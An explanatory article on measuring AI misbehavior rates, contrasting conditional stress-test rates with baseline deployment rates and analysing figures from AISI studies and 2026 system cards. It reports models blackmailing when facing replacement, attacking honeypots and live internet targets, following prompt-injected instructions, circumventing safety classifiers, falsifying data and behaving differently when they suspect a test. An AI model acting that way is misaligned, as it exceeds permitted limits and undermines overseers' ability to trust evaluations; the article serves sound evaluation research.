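Revising a scenario until the model misbehaves can inflate the measured rate through luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat to the model, with 50 runs of each, and the model's true rate is 2 percent in all of them. There is about an 80 percent chance that at least one version will show three or more failures, a rate of at least 6 percent. If the tester keeps that version, removes the threat, and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back toward 2 percent. The threat will seem to have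 tripled the rate even though it had no effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this problem circular analysis, because the tester uses the same results to choose the scenario and to draw conclusions from it. Running the original scenario again would expose the error, because its rate would fall too.

Running a scenario more times doesn't show whether it is typical of its class. For example, there might be 1,000 equally common scenarios in which a model learns that it faces replacement, and the model might blackmail someone in 96 percent of runs of one scenario and in no runs of the others. The conditional rate for "faces replacement" would then be about 0.1 percent. A tester who searched until blackmail appeared would find that one scenario and report 96 percent. Repeat runs would confirm the figure for that scenario, but it would be about 1,000 times the rate for the class.

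A search can also miss the situations in which the model misbehaves, and the reported rate will then be zero, which is too low. The rate from a handful of hand-written scenarios can be higher or lower than the rate for the whole class.

### The comparison with ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI argued that research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, was repeating a mistake from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but rarely counted how often such signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the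 signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues think a test scenario can prompt a model in much the same way. They object that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. In their view, the result shows that models can behave this way but reveals "relatively little about their propensity" to do so, or about how common the behavior would be in the real world.

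They also object to studies without a suitable comparison. Showing that a model sometimes misbehaves isn't enough, because random variation and ordinary mistakes will produce some bad behavior in any model. In some shutdown tests, a model must finish a set of problems but also receives an order to shut down, and it sometimes carries on. To check whether shutdown itself matters, researchers could give the model a harmless conflict with the same structure, such as telling it to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result is evidence of trouble with conflicting instructions rather than a drive to survive.

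This criticism is correct about the limits of the blackmail rates, but the study is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that searching for a failure is reasonable when the aim is to show that a model's safeguards can fail. One reproducible case of blackmail refutes the claim that training has made blackmail impossible, though it isn't enough to estimate how often blackmail will happen or to establish why the model did it.

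### How *Propensity Inference* varies the conditions

*Propensity Inference*, which AISI published in April 2026, is partly a response to this criticism. It mainly examines what makes models misbehave more or less often, rather than how often they misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 12 features of a situation, which they call factors, that might affect the rate. Six are "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model pursuing a goal of its own. The other six give such a model no additional reason to misbehave.

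| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid actions people wouldn't want |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the model's | Instructions to act alone or consult people |
| Whether the model or another AI faces a threat | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
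| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is supposedly private | Label on the section for its reasoning |

The 11 test environments include all but a few of these factors. In one, a model that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the model. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI. Misbehavior broadly means acting against norms or human intentions without being told to, and each environment has its own specific definition. GPT-5 graded the results.

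The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. For each sample, a program set the factors at random and independently of one another. This keeps a goal conflict, for example, from always appearing with a threat, which would make it impossible to tell their effects apart.

Järviniemi and colleagues took several precautions against circular analysis. When they revised an environment to bring out misbehavior, they tried the revision on random combinations of factors, not just on the combination most likely to produce it. They also tried it on randomly chosen models, so that the environments wouldn't be tuned to one model's weaknesses. They publicly registered their research questions and planned analysis in advance, though they later made some small changes, which they disclose.

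These precautions make comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the team acknowledges that the environments still aren't typical of real use. Across all the samples, models misbehaved 21 percent of the time. That figure isn't an estimate of any rate in deployment, because the team revised the environments to produce misbehavior and oversampled the conditions they expected to cause it. For example, three-quarters of the samples were set to include a goal conflict, and half were set to include a threat to replace the model.

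### Odds ratios

To separate the effects of the 12 factors, the team used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If P is the probability of misbehavior, the model is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₂

P / (1 − P) is the odds of misbehavior, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The starting level, a, can differ for every combination of model and environment. Each w is the contribution of one factor at its current setting, such as "goal conflict present". Because the contributions add up on a logarithmic scale, changing a factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number, called the odds ratio.

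An odds ratio of 20:1 multiplies the odds by 20. What that does to the rate depends on where the rate starts:

- A rate of 0.01 percent has odds of about 0.0001. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.002, which is a rate of about 0.2 percent.
- A rate of 10 percent has odds of about 0.111. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.22, and 2.22 / (1 + 2.22) is a rate of about 69 percent.

The rate rises almost exactly 20-fold in the first case but only about sevenfold in the second, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

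Using odds helps because a simple difference in rates can mislead. Increases from 1 to 5 percent and from 50 to 54 percent are both four points, but the first makes misbehavior five times as common. Going from 1 to 2 percent, from 33 to 50 percent, or from 96 to 98 percent roughly doubles the odds.

If a goal conflict has an odds ratio of 1.5:1, calculating how often the model misbehaves under that conflict requires knowing how often it misbehaves without it. The ratio may also differ between a test environment, where models misbehave a fifth of the time, and real use, where they may do so once in 10,000 tasks.

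The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. The team briefly checked for exceptions involving one of the factors and found none that were significant. In a few selected combinations of model and environment, they also tested a fuller version of the regression with additional factors. It explained roughly half of the variation that the settings could account for, and the 12 main factors often explained much less. The published odds ratios are therefore averages, and the effect in a particular situation may be quite different.

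### What made the models misbehave more

Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the explained variation in behavior. Their share was between 30 and 70 percent for most models and did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The exact split doesn't mean much, since it depends on which 12 factors the team chose.

The results for individual factors are more informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a shorter account of the study, puts the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts at roughly a factor of 1.5 each. An effect of that size raises a misbehavior rate of 10 percent to about 14 percent. These two factors increased misbehavior in 92 percent of the cases where they had a clear effect. Models misbehaved less when told not to do things people wouldn't want, or when told to consult people if unsure.

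Whether misbehavior would work made little difference. That is some evidence against the models calculating how to reach a goal, because a model doing so should misbehave less when misbehavior would fail. But the evidence is weak, because the clues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while the goal conflicts and threats sometimes took up several paragraphs.

The most worrying trend was that goal conflicts seemed to affect more capable models more strongly. Much of this trend came from one environment, in which a user asks the model to email a colleague to oppose a purchase of computer chips. When there was a goal conflict, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The graders counted this as misbehavior because the decision was urgent, but checking with the user before reopening a decision management had already made could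 equally be good judgment.

Järviniemi and colleagues reran the analysis without that environment and three others where it was debatable whether the model had done anything wrong. The effects of goal conflicts and goal instructions became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The trend therefore depends heavily on what counts as misbehavior.

AISI's shorter account of the study concludes that misbehavior in earlier demonstrations was "in part indicative of genuine misalignment". The full paper is more cautious and states that the work gives no direct evidence on deeper questions such as whether models are scheming. The reanalysis supports the paper's reading. The experiment can show that a goal conflict raised the rate of misbehavior in these environments, but this could happen either because a model acts on its own goals or because it stops to ask when people disagree.

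## What system cards report

A recent system card usually reports both baseline and conditional rates, sometimes only a page apart, but rarely labels which is which. To tell them apart, a reader has to check what situation the model faced, what each percentage is a share of, and how often that situation comes up in real use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released within six weeks of each other in 2026, show how much work this takes.

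### Astra's replayed coding tasks

OpenAI compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 replayed coding tasks. Astra received 34 serious flags, a rate of 0.063 percent, and Sol received 73, a rate of 0.135 percent. OpenAI describes this as 53 percent fewer. Astra very likely did better, but the counts are so small that a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 30 to 70 percent.

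The rate also depends on which severity levels OpenAI counts. Its monitor grades each task from 0 to 4, and all 34 flags were at level 3. Neither model reached level 4, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Levels 1 and 2, which include overstating confidence or claiming success too readily, came up in 13.62 percent of Astra's tasks and 19.46 percent of Sol's. If these levels count as misbehavior, Astra's rate in the same replay rises from one coding task in 1,600 to one in seven. Astra improved on Sol overall but drew more flags for searching for credentials.

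The 54,218 tasks all came from OpenAI employees. They include only tasks that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI therefore treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of how safe the model is for customers.

Astra also seems to have suspected a test more often than models do in real work. Its written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI checked whether this explained the improvement by dropping every task in which either model expressed this suspicion. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. The check can't remove tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

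In late September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, to the card. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks (0.083 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 in the same set (0.131 percent). The older model's rate barely changed between the two sets of tasks, which suggests the measurement is fairly stable. The gap between GPT-6 Sol and Astra is small enough to be due to chance.

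OpenAI has published similar estimates for chat. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with the new model and counted how often the responses contained disallowed content. It reported these results in a section on "representative prompts", separately from those on challenging prompts, which is about as close as a system card comes to labeling a rate as a baseline.

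### OpenAI's stress tests

Most of the other alignment figures in Astra's card are conditional. One comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to capture a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. This honeypot was easier to break into than the assigned target.

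The test gave each model a nearly impossible task, with an easier but forbidden target (the honeypot) within reach and no cyber safeguards running. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of runs. Few users will create these conditions, so Sol's 55.4 percent is compatible with its 0.135 percent in the coding replay.

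A second test gives a model a browsing task without an internet connection. The model can reach only a simulated message board, where posts urge it to take improper actions such as disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the improper instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with the board in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. GPT-6 Sol, whose rate in the coding replay was close to Astra's, followed them in 11 percent.

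OpenAI calculates these percentages only from runs in which the model found the board. Most of the models found it in nearly every run, but GPT-6 Luna found it in just 76 percent. OpenAI also revised this test repeatedly to bring out the behavior, which creates a risk of circular analysis. If the revisions relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's responses, its 52 percent rate is partly a result of OpenAI looking for a scenario that would bring out the behavior in that model.

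A third set of tests puts models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counts outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. OpenAI ran them with and without a written policy telling the model when to get the user's approval:

| Share of runs with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
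| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra's advantage is more than fivefold in the first row and less than threefold in the second. Users get the policy by default, so the second row is a better guide to what they will encounter, although the scenarios are still deliberately difficult.

A model's conditional rate can change between editions of the same card. When OpenAI reran slightly updated versions of its tests in September, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of honeypot attacks rose from 55.4 to 59.6 percent, and its rate of attempts to get around a reviewer's refusal rose from 5 to 7.3 percent. Anyone comparing Astra with a later model needs results from the same version of the test.

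### The warnings attached to the figures

OpenAI discloses most of these limits. The card warns that error rates on its set of challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic." It gives similar warnings for its tests of teen safety, factual accuracy, deception in coding, and resistance to attack.

OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models handled badly, which also puts older models at a disadvantage in comparisons. The effect is clearest for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. OpenAI had other AI models write jailbreaks aimed at its past models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of those about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3 percent.

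OpenAI says it expected low scores from older models such as Sol because the prompts targeted them, so Sol's score is not an estimate of how it treats ordinary biology requests. At least part of Astra's lead is probably real, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several turns. To learn how large the lead is, OpenAI would also have to run both models on prompts written to defeat Astra.

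Results are sometimes repeated without their warnings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, repeats that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" but omits the caution about internal and external use. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

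### What outside evaluators found

The card also summarizes work by AISI, whose cyber simulation produced the 12 percent rate of out-of-scope attacks. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning every time but often exceeded them. Ignorance of the rules therefore doesn't explain the attacks. Astra tried to ask for permission in 81 percent of cases, and in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The card doesn't make clear whether those two percentages refer to all the runs or only to the subset.

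Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed to real flaws in it. AISI notes that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the 12 percent figure would be much weaker evidence about its behavior on real networks. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. In a separate test, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

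The card uses "baseline" in two senses, neither of which refers to ordinary use. In Apollo Research's test, Astra falsified data labels 17 times in 10,000 runs, which the card calls "baseline runs", and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 36 times in 100 runs. "Baseline" here means the standard version of Apollo's scenario, without the added explanation of harm. With or without that explanation, the scenario puts the model in a constructed research task, so both versions give conditional rates. Elsewhere in the card, "baseline capabilities" means the model's behavior without safeguards around it.

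The rate of 0.17 percent comes from 10,000 runs and is statistically precise, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.10 to 0.27 percent. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's samples contained stated suspicions of being tested 41.1 percent of the time at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo, which had only three days for its testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, a doubt that more runs wouldn't resolve.

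### Anthropic's monitoring figure

The closest figures to a baseline rate in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 come from automated offline monitoring of the company's internal traffic. The monitor found attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and the same was true of answers that misled users about how the model had reached them. Attempts to get into a service illegitimately were rarer still. In one, an early version of the model guessed common passwords after being accidentally logged out. The monitor found no overtly malicious acts and no long-running deception.

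Anthropic gives these rates as ceilings and doesn't report the number of cases or completions behind them. Ceilings also make progress hard to track, since a drop from 0.008 to 0.002 percent wouldn't change the figure in the card. Anthropic says only that Opus 5 circumvents restrictions about as often as Claude Mythos 5, a more specialized and in some areas more capable model.

The monitored traffic also includes some test transcripts and traffic from earlier versions of Opus 5, and several of the cases Anthropic describes happened during evaluations. The figure is best read as an overall rate for a mixture of employees' work and testing. The rate for work alone could be higher or lower.

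AISI tested Opus 5 under a much narrower condition. It gave the model a transcript in which an AI was already undermining safety research, and checked whether the model would carry on. Anthropic reproduces the results:

| Model | Continued undermining the research |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% (2 of 1,482) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% |

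Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by a factor of about 100 on this measure, although they were about equally likely to circumvent restrictions in Anthropic's monitoring. The two measurements cover different behavior, so they don't contradict each other. AISI also warns that Opus 5 can recognize AISI's tests. When asked to compare pairs of transcripts, the model distinguished real deployment data from AISI's synthetic reproductions with 95 percent accuracy.

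### Why an audit score is neither rate

Anthropic bases much of its claim that Opus 5 is its best-aligned model to date on an automated behavioral audit. Another AI model, the investigator, gets one of about 1,600 scenario descriptions and tries to draw out interesting behavior from Opus 5. It can play the user, write the instructions, supply tools, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deception of the user, reckless tool use, and self-preservation. Anthropic runs each scenario twice, for about 3,200 sessions, and reports the average score out of 10 on each dimension.

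An average score combines how often something happens with how bad it is. Suppose a model's average on one dimension is a tenth of a point above the lowest possible score. That average could come from a model that is slightly careless in one session in ten, scoring one point above the minimum each time, or from a model that does something serious in one session in 80, scoring eight points above the minimum.

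The denominator is also a problem, because the judge scores every session on every dimension that could possibly apply. A conversation about personal finance, for example, also gets a score for harmful sexual content, so adding more finance scenarios would lower the average for sexual content even if the model didn't change. The scenarios also combine attempted misuse, temptations and routine requests, so the score can't be a conditional rate for any single condition. Nor can it be a baseline rate, because Anthropic wrote most of the scenarios by hand to explore edge cases. For this reason, Anthropic considers the scores valuable mainly for comparing models.

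In the audit, Opus 5 scored better overall than Opus 4.8, and much better on reckless tool use, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often. Both models faced the same scenarios and judge, so the mix of scenarios can't by itself explain the difference, though a different mix might have changed its size.

Comparisons still depend on the judge. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for that model, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared blind spots. The critique also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, but accepts that none of this shows Opus 4.8 to be unsafe. The objection about evaluators applies to the Opus 5 audit too, because its investigators and judge were all Anthropic models.

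A model's audit scores can differ from those of the product built on it. When certain safety classifiers are triggered, Anthropic's deployed system passes the request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. Audit scores were slightly worse on some dimensions with this fallback on, because Opus 5, the better-aligned model, handled fewer of the requests. Anthropic still believes the full system is safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of helping someone do harm.

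### One experiment, two units

Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In one test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5 percent). The first rate is more useful for judging the risk from a single attack, and the second for judging the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

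Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on the unit. Anthropic repeated the test with probes that scan incoming material for hidden instructions. For Opus 5, both figures fell, to 0.18 percent of attempts and 4 scenarios. For Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. Chance may account for some of this divergence, but a card that reported only one of the figures would not have shown it.

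The upper bound implied by zero observed failures also depends on what counts as a trial. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents built on Astra, by sending 500 simulated emails to the agent in each of 100 runs. A third of the emails, 16,600, were attacks, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.02 percent per email if each attack email counts as an independent trial, but 3 percent if only the runs do. The emails in a run share an agent and a growing history, so they aren't fully independent, and the appropriate bound is somewhere between the two.

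Longer runs also give a model more chances to fail. In another test of dots, the agent had to keep track of what it was allowed to do across a chain of tasks. It moderately overstepped in 8.6 percent of seven-task chains and 19.7 percent of twelve-task chains. If every task carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve-task chains would be about 14 percent. The risk per task may therefore grow as the chain gets longer, and a published percentage would mean little without the chain length.

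### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results from the two cards. The last column shows whether the card gives an estimate of exposure with the result.

| Measurement | Result | Counted over | Rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, coding replay | 0.063% (34 flags) | 54,218 tasks, final turn only | Near baseline | Not needed |
| GPT-6 Sol, coding replay | 0.083% (42 flags) | 50,319 tasks, final turn only | Near baseline | Not needed |
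| Claude Opus 5, circumventing restrictions | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions | Near baseline | Not needed |
| GPT-6 Astra, honeypot | 0% | Runs on the hardest cyber problems | Conditional | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, following message-board instructions | 0% | Runs in which it found the board | Conditional | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, AISI cyber simulation | 12% (60 attacks) | 499 runs | Conditional | None |
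| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo data labeling | 0.17% (17 falsifications) | 10,000 runs | Conditional | None |
| Claude Opus 5, AISI research sabotage | 0.1% (2 continuations) | 1,482 runs with sabotage under way | Conditional | None |
| Claude Opus 5, coding prompt injection | 0.56%, or 13 of 40 | Attempts, or scenarios | Conditional | None |
| Claude Opus 5, behavioral audit | Average scores, maximum 10 | About 3,200 sessions | Neither | Not applicable |

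### Comparing developers

Opus 5's rate is less than a sixth of Astra's (first and third rows), but the two aren't directly comparable because the companies count different units. OpenAI counts whole final turns, in which the model may use many tools, and Anthropic counts completions. If a completion is a single output between tool calls, as the term usually implies, one turn can contain dozens.

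Suppose the true rate for Opus 5 were 0.01 percent per completion, with failures spread evenly. Its rate per turn would match Astra's if turns averaged about six completions. If they averaged 30, it would be about 0.3 percent, nearly five times Astra's. The true rate per completion could also be far below 0.01 percent, in which case Opus 5 would have the lower rate per turn. The published figures are not enough to tell which model misbehaves less often, even before allowing for differences in how the companies define misbehavior, the monitors they use, and the kinds of work covered.

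Prompt injection allows a better comparison because both companies used attacks collected by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems' defenses. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, and OpenAI gives 8.5 percent for Astra. These figures aren't directly comparable either, because the tests differed. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both cards, was 20.0 percent in Anthropic's test and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from early 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810 that included later ones. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, whereas OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

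Both tests included Sol, so their results can be roughly compared. Attackers succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol, and about a third as often against Astra as against Sol. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra does, unless the later attacks would have been unusually effective against Opus 5. Developers could make many more of their figures comparable by including one shared model in their tests.

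### When exposure is missing

A reader can't turn a conditional rate into an overall one without knowing the exposure. One of OpenAI's simplest tests measures whether a model admits that its search tool is unavailable when a question normally requires a web search. In the updated version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it 77.8 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 1.6 percent for Astra. If search is down for one in 100 of the requests that need it, Sol will mislead users this way on about 0.8 percent of those requests, or about 0.0008 percent if search is down for one in 100,000. OpenAI could probably get the exposure from its server logs.

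Exposure to attacks is harder to estimate because attackers hide and change their methods. The test of dots made a third of incoming email malicious, which is useful for finding weaknesses but doesn't show how often attacks reach a normal inbox. For the honeypot, estimating exposure would require deciding how similar a real task must be to count as the same condition.

One figure in Astra's card can serve as an exposure estimate. To check how realistic its simulation was, OpenAI measured how often a model showed signs of suspecting a test in the original coding traffic, and the rate was 0.76 percent. For the condition "the model thinks this may be a test", q is therefore roughly 0.0076 among those employees' tasks. The same method, running a grader over real traffic to detect a condition instead of misbehavior, could estimate q for other conditions that leave visible traces.

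Anthropic describes the overall level of risk in words. It rates the alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses the same phrase and adds that the risk is higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A verbal rating can reflect evidence that can't be expressed as a rate. For example, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. But readers can't tell whether "very low" means one serious incident in a million tasks or one in a billion.

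## Whether one rate can be inferred from the other

Neither rate can be inferred from the other without an assumption about how a model's behavior with the condition relates to its behavior without it. By definition, no context counts toward both rates, so any value of one is compatible with any value of the other. A way to infer one from the other would be useful because developers can't easily measure the baseline rate before release, and they can't test every condition a deployed model will meet.

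### The bounding argument

People usually assume that stress tests are harsher than anything a model will face in deployment. If a model behaves well in them, it should behave at least as well in ordinary work, just as a bridge that holds 40 loaded trucks will hold a car. The tester then doesn't need to know how often each situation arises, because the rate of misbehavior in the test is an upper bound on the rate in any of them.

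Suppose that every deployment context x has a counterpart t among the test scenarios, with a misbehavior rate p(t) at least as high as p(x). Then the overall rate in deployment, r, can't exceed the highest p(t) in the test. It can exceed the average p(t), and most published figures are averages. If a model misbehaves in half the runs of one scenario and in no runs of 99 others, its average is 0.5 percent, but r could be far higher if most real use resembles the one bad scenario.

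The argument has three premises: pressure only raises misbehavior, the tests cover the situations that trigger misbehavior in real use, and the model behaves in the tests as it would outside them. All three hold for a bridge, since more weight always means more strain and a bridge responds to a test load as it does to traffic, but each can fail for a language model.

**Pressure can lower misbehavior.** In Apollo's research task, Astra's rare falsifications disappeared when the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do. A tester who raised the stakes to make the scenario harsher would have measured less misbehavior.

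A model can also misbehave in low-stakes situations when it doesn't in a dramatic scenario. OpenAI built a test in which a model doing office work has just run into a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI notes that most of these situations are low-stakes. Astra never attacked the honeypot, which was a far more extreme temptation, so its rate of zero there doesn't limit how often it might overstep its limits in general.

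**Tests can miss the real triggers.** In July 2026, during a routine AISI cyber evaluation, agents began acting against targets on the live internet. AISI later identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, according to an AISI paper that Willison quotes, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project in an attempted supply-chain attack. The attempts failed.

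AISI based its later test of Astra on incidents like this. But a test built from past incidents covers only triggers that someone has already found. Help Net Security reports that AISI regards spotting new kinds of failure as an urgent open problem. Some triggers are also so ordinary that no one would think of them as pressure. Calculator hacking, for example, needed only a browser tool and some arithmetic.

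**The model may not treat the test as real.** If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the measured rate is too low to serve as a ceiling. If it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake, the measured rate is still a ceiling, but higher than it needs to be. AISI couldn't tell how far Astra's simulated attacks were due to it thinking nothing was at stake.

Even if it accounted for all of them, that would be only slightly reassuring, because a model that mistakes a real network for a simulation may behave there as it does in simulations. AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. AISI is also unsure how far the model in its own July incident understood that it was acting against real people.

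### Adversarial prompts and replayed traffic

In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues directly tested whether conditional rates predict ordinary ones. They took the failure rates on the challenging prompts in OpenAI's system cards and checked whether a rise or fall from one model to the next matched the change in real ChatGPT traffic. They then did the same with the failure rates on replayed ordinary conversations.

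The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of those 13 cases, and replayed traffic did so in 12. Across all 27 cases, challenging prompts were correct in 16 and replayed traffic in 20.

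The difference between 7 and 12 comes from only two kinds of content, extremism and help with violent wrongdoing. No model failed on any challenging prompt about extremism, so the prompt results predicted no change all three times, but the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000 responses. For help with violent wrongdoing, the prompt results twice predicted a change in the wrong direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for instance, failures on the prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, but the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

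Without the three extremism cases, the scores are 7 and 9 out of 10. Replayed traffic is probably the better guide, but the evidence is limited. It also doesn't extend to deception or to agents that exceed their permissions, because the challenging prompts covered only disallowed content.

The same data show how loose a ceiling the bounding argument provides even when it holds:

| GPT-5.4 | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in real traffic, per 100,000 | Ratio |
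|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | About 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | About 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | About 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | About 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | None |

GPT-5.4 failed more often on violence than on sexual content when given challenging prompts, but in real traffic sexual content was eight times as common as violence. The last row shows that a failure rate of zero on challenging prompts can occur alongside a rate above zero in ordinary use. This is possible because even 1,000 prompts without a failure would only show that the rate is below about 300 per 100,000.

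Williams and colleagues also tried to convert one rate into the other. For each kind of content they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

The line, with α and β estimated from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, predicted a real harassment rate of 47.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, closer to the true 63.4 than the replay's 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing it predicted 0.7, but the real rate was 11.4.

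Replay did better on six of the nine kinds of content and slightly better on average (p = 0.047). The team had corrected an error that made the converted forecasts look worse than they were, but did so after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't count the result as confirmatory. Three models are also very few for fitting a line with two unknowns. Conditional rates seem to carry some information about ordinary use, but converting them requires real traffic from earlier models, which outsiders rarely have.

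### Evaluation awareness

One possible reason for the gap between tests and real use is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of replayed ones as evaluations. For traditional evaluations, which ranged from math problems to tests for scheming, the figure was 98.9 to 100 percent.

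The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic tended to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show that a model could tell most tests from real use, and so could behave differently in tests, but not that it notices them without being asked. The detector identified nearly every transcript in all 15 sets of scheming tests, but in eight of the sets the model's written reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. In another set, about sabotaging safety evaluations, it mentioned one 44 percent of the time. The model may sometimes have noticed without writing it down, but the detector's success doesn't show that it did.

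The figures also don't show that recognizing a test changes what a model does. The team had a monitor read the model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 4, how strongly awareness of a test had influenced its decisions. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and almost zero in real traffic. But the monitor relied on the model's stated reasons, which may not be what drove its decisions. The rating also doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. OpenAI's card for Astra acknowledges that a model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it thinks it is in a toy environment.

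Showing that signs of a test change a model's behavior requires an experiment that presents the same task with and without those signs. Comparing ordinary traffic with a scheming test can't show this, because the two also differ in the task, the tools available, and how tempting misbehavior is.

### The dispute over Astra

Astra's results have given this question practical importance. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, honeypot attacks and compliance with improper message-board instructions both fell from over half of runs to zero, while serious flags in replayed coding work fell only by half.

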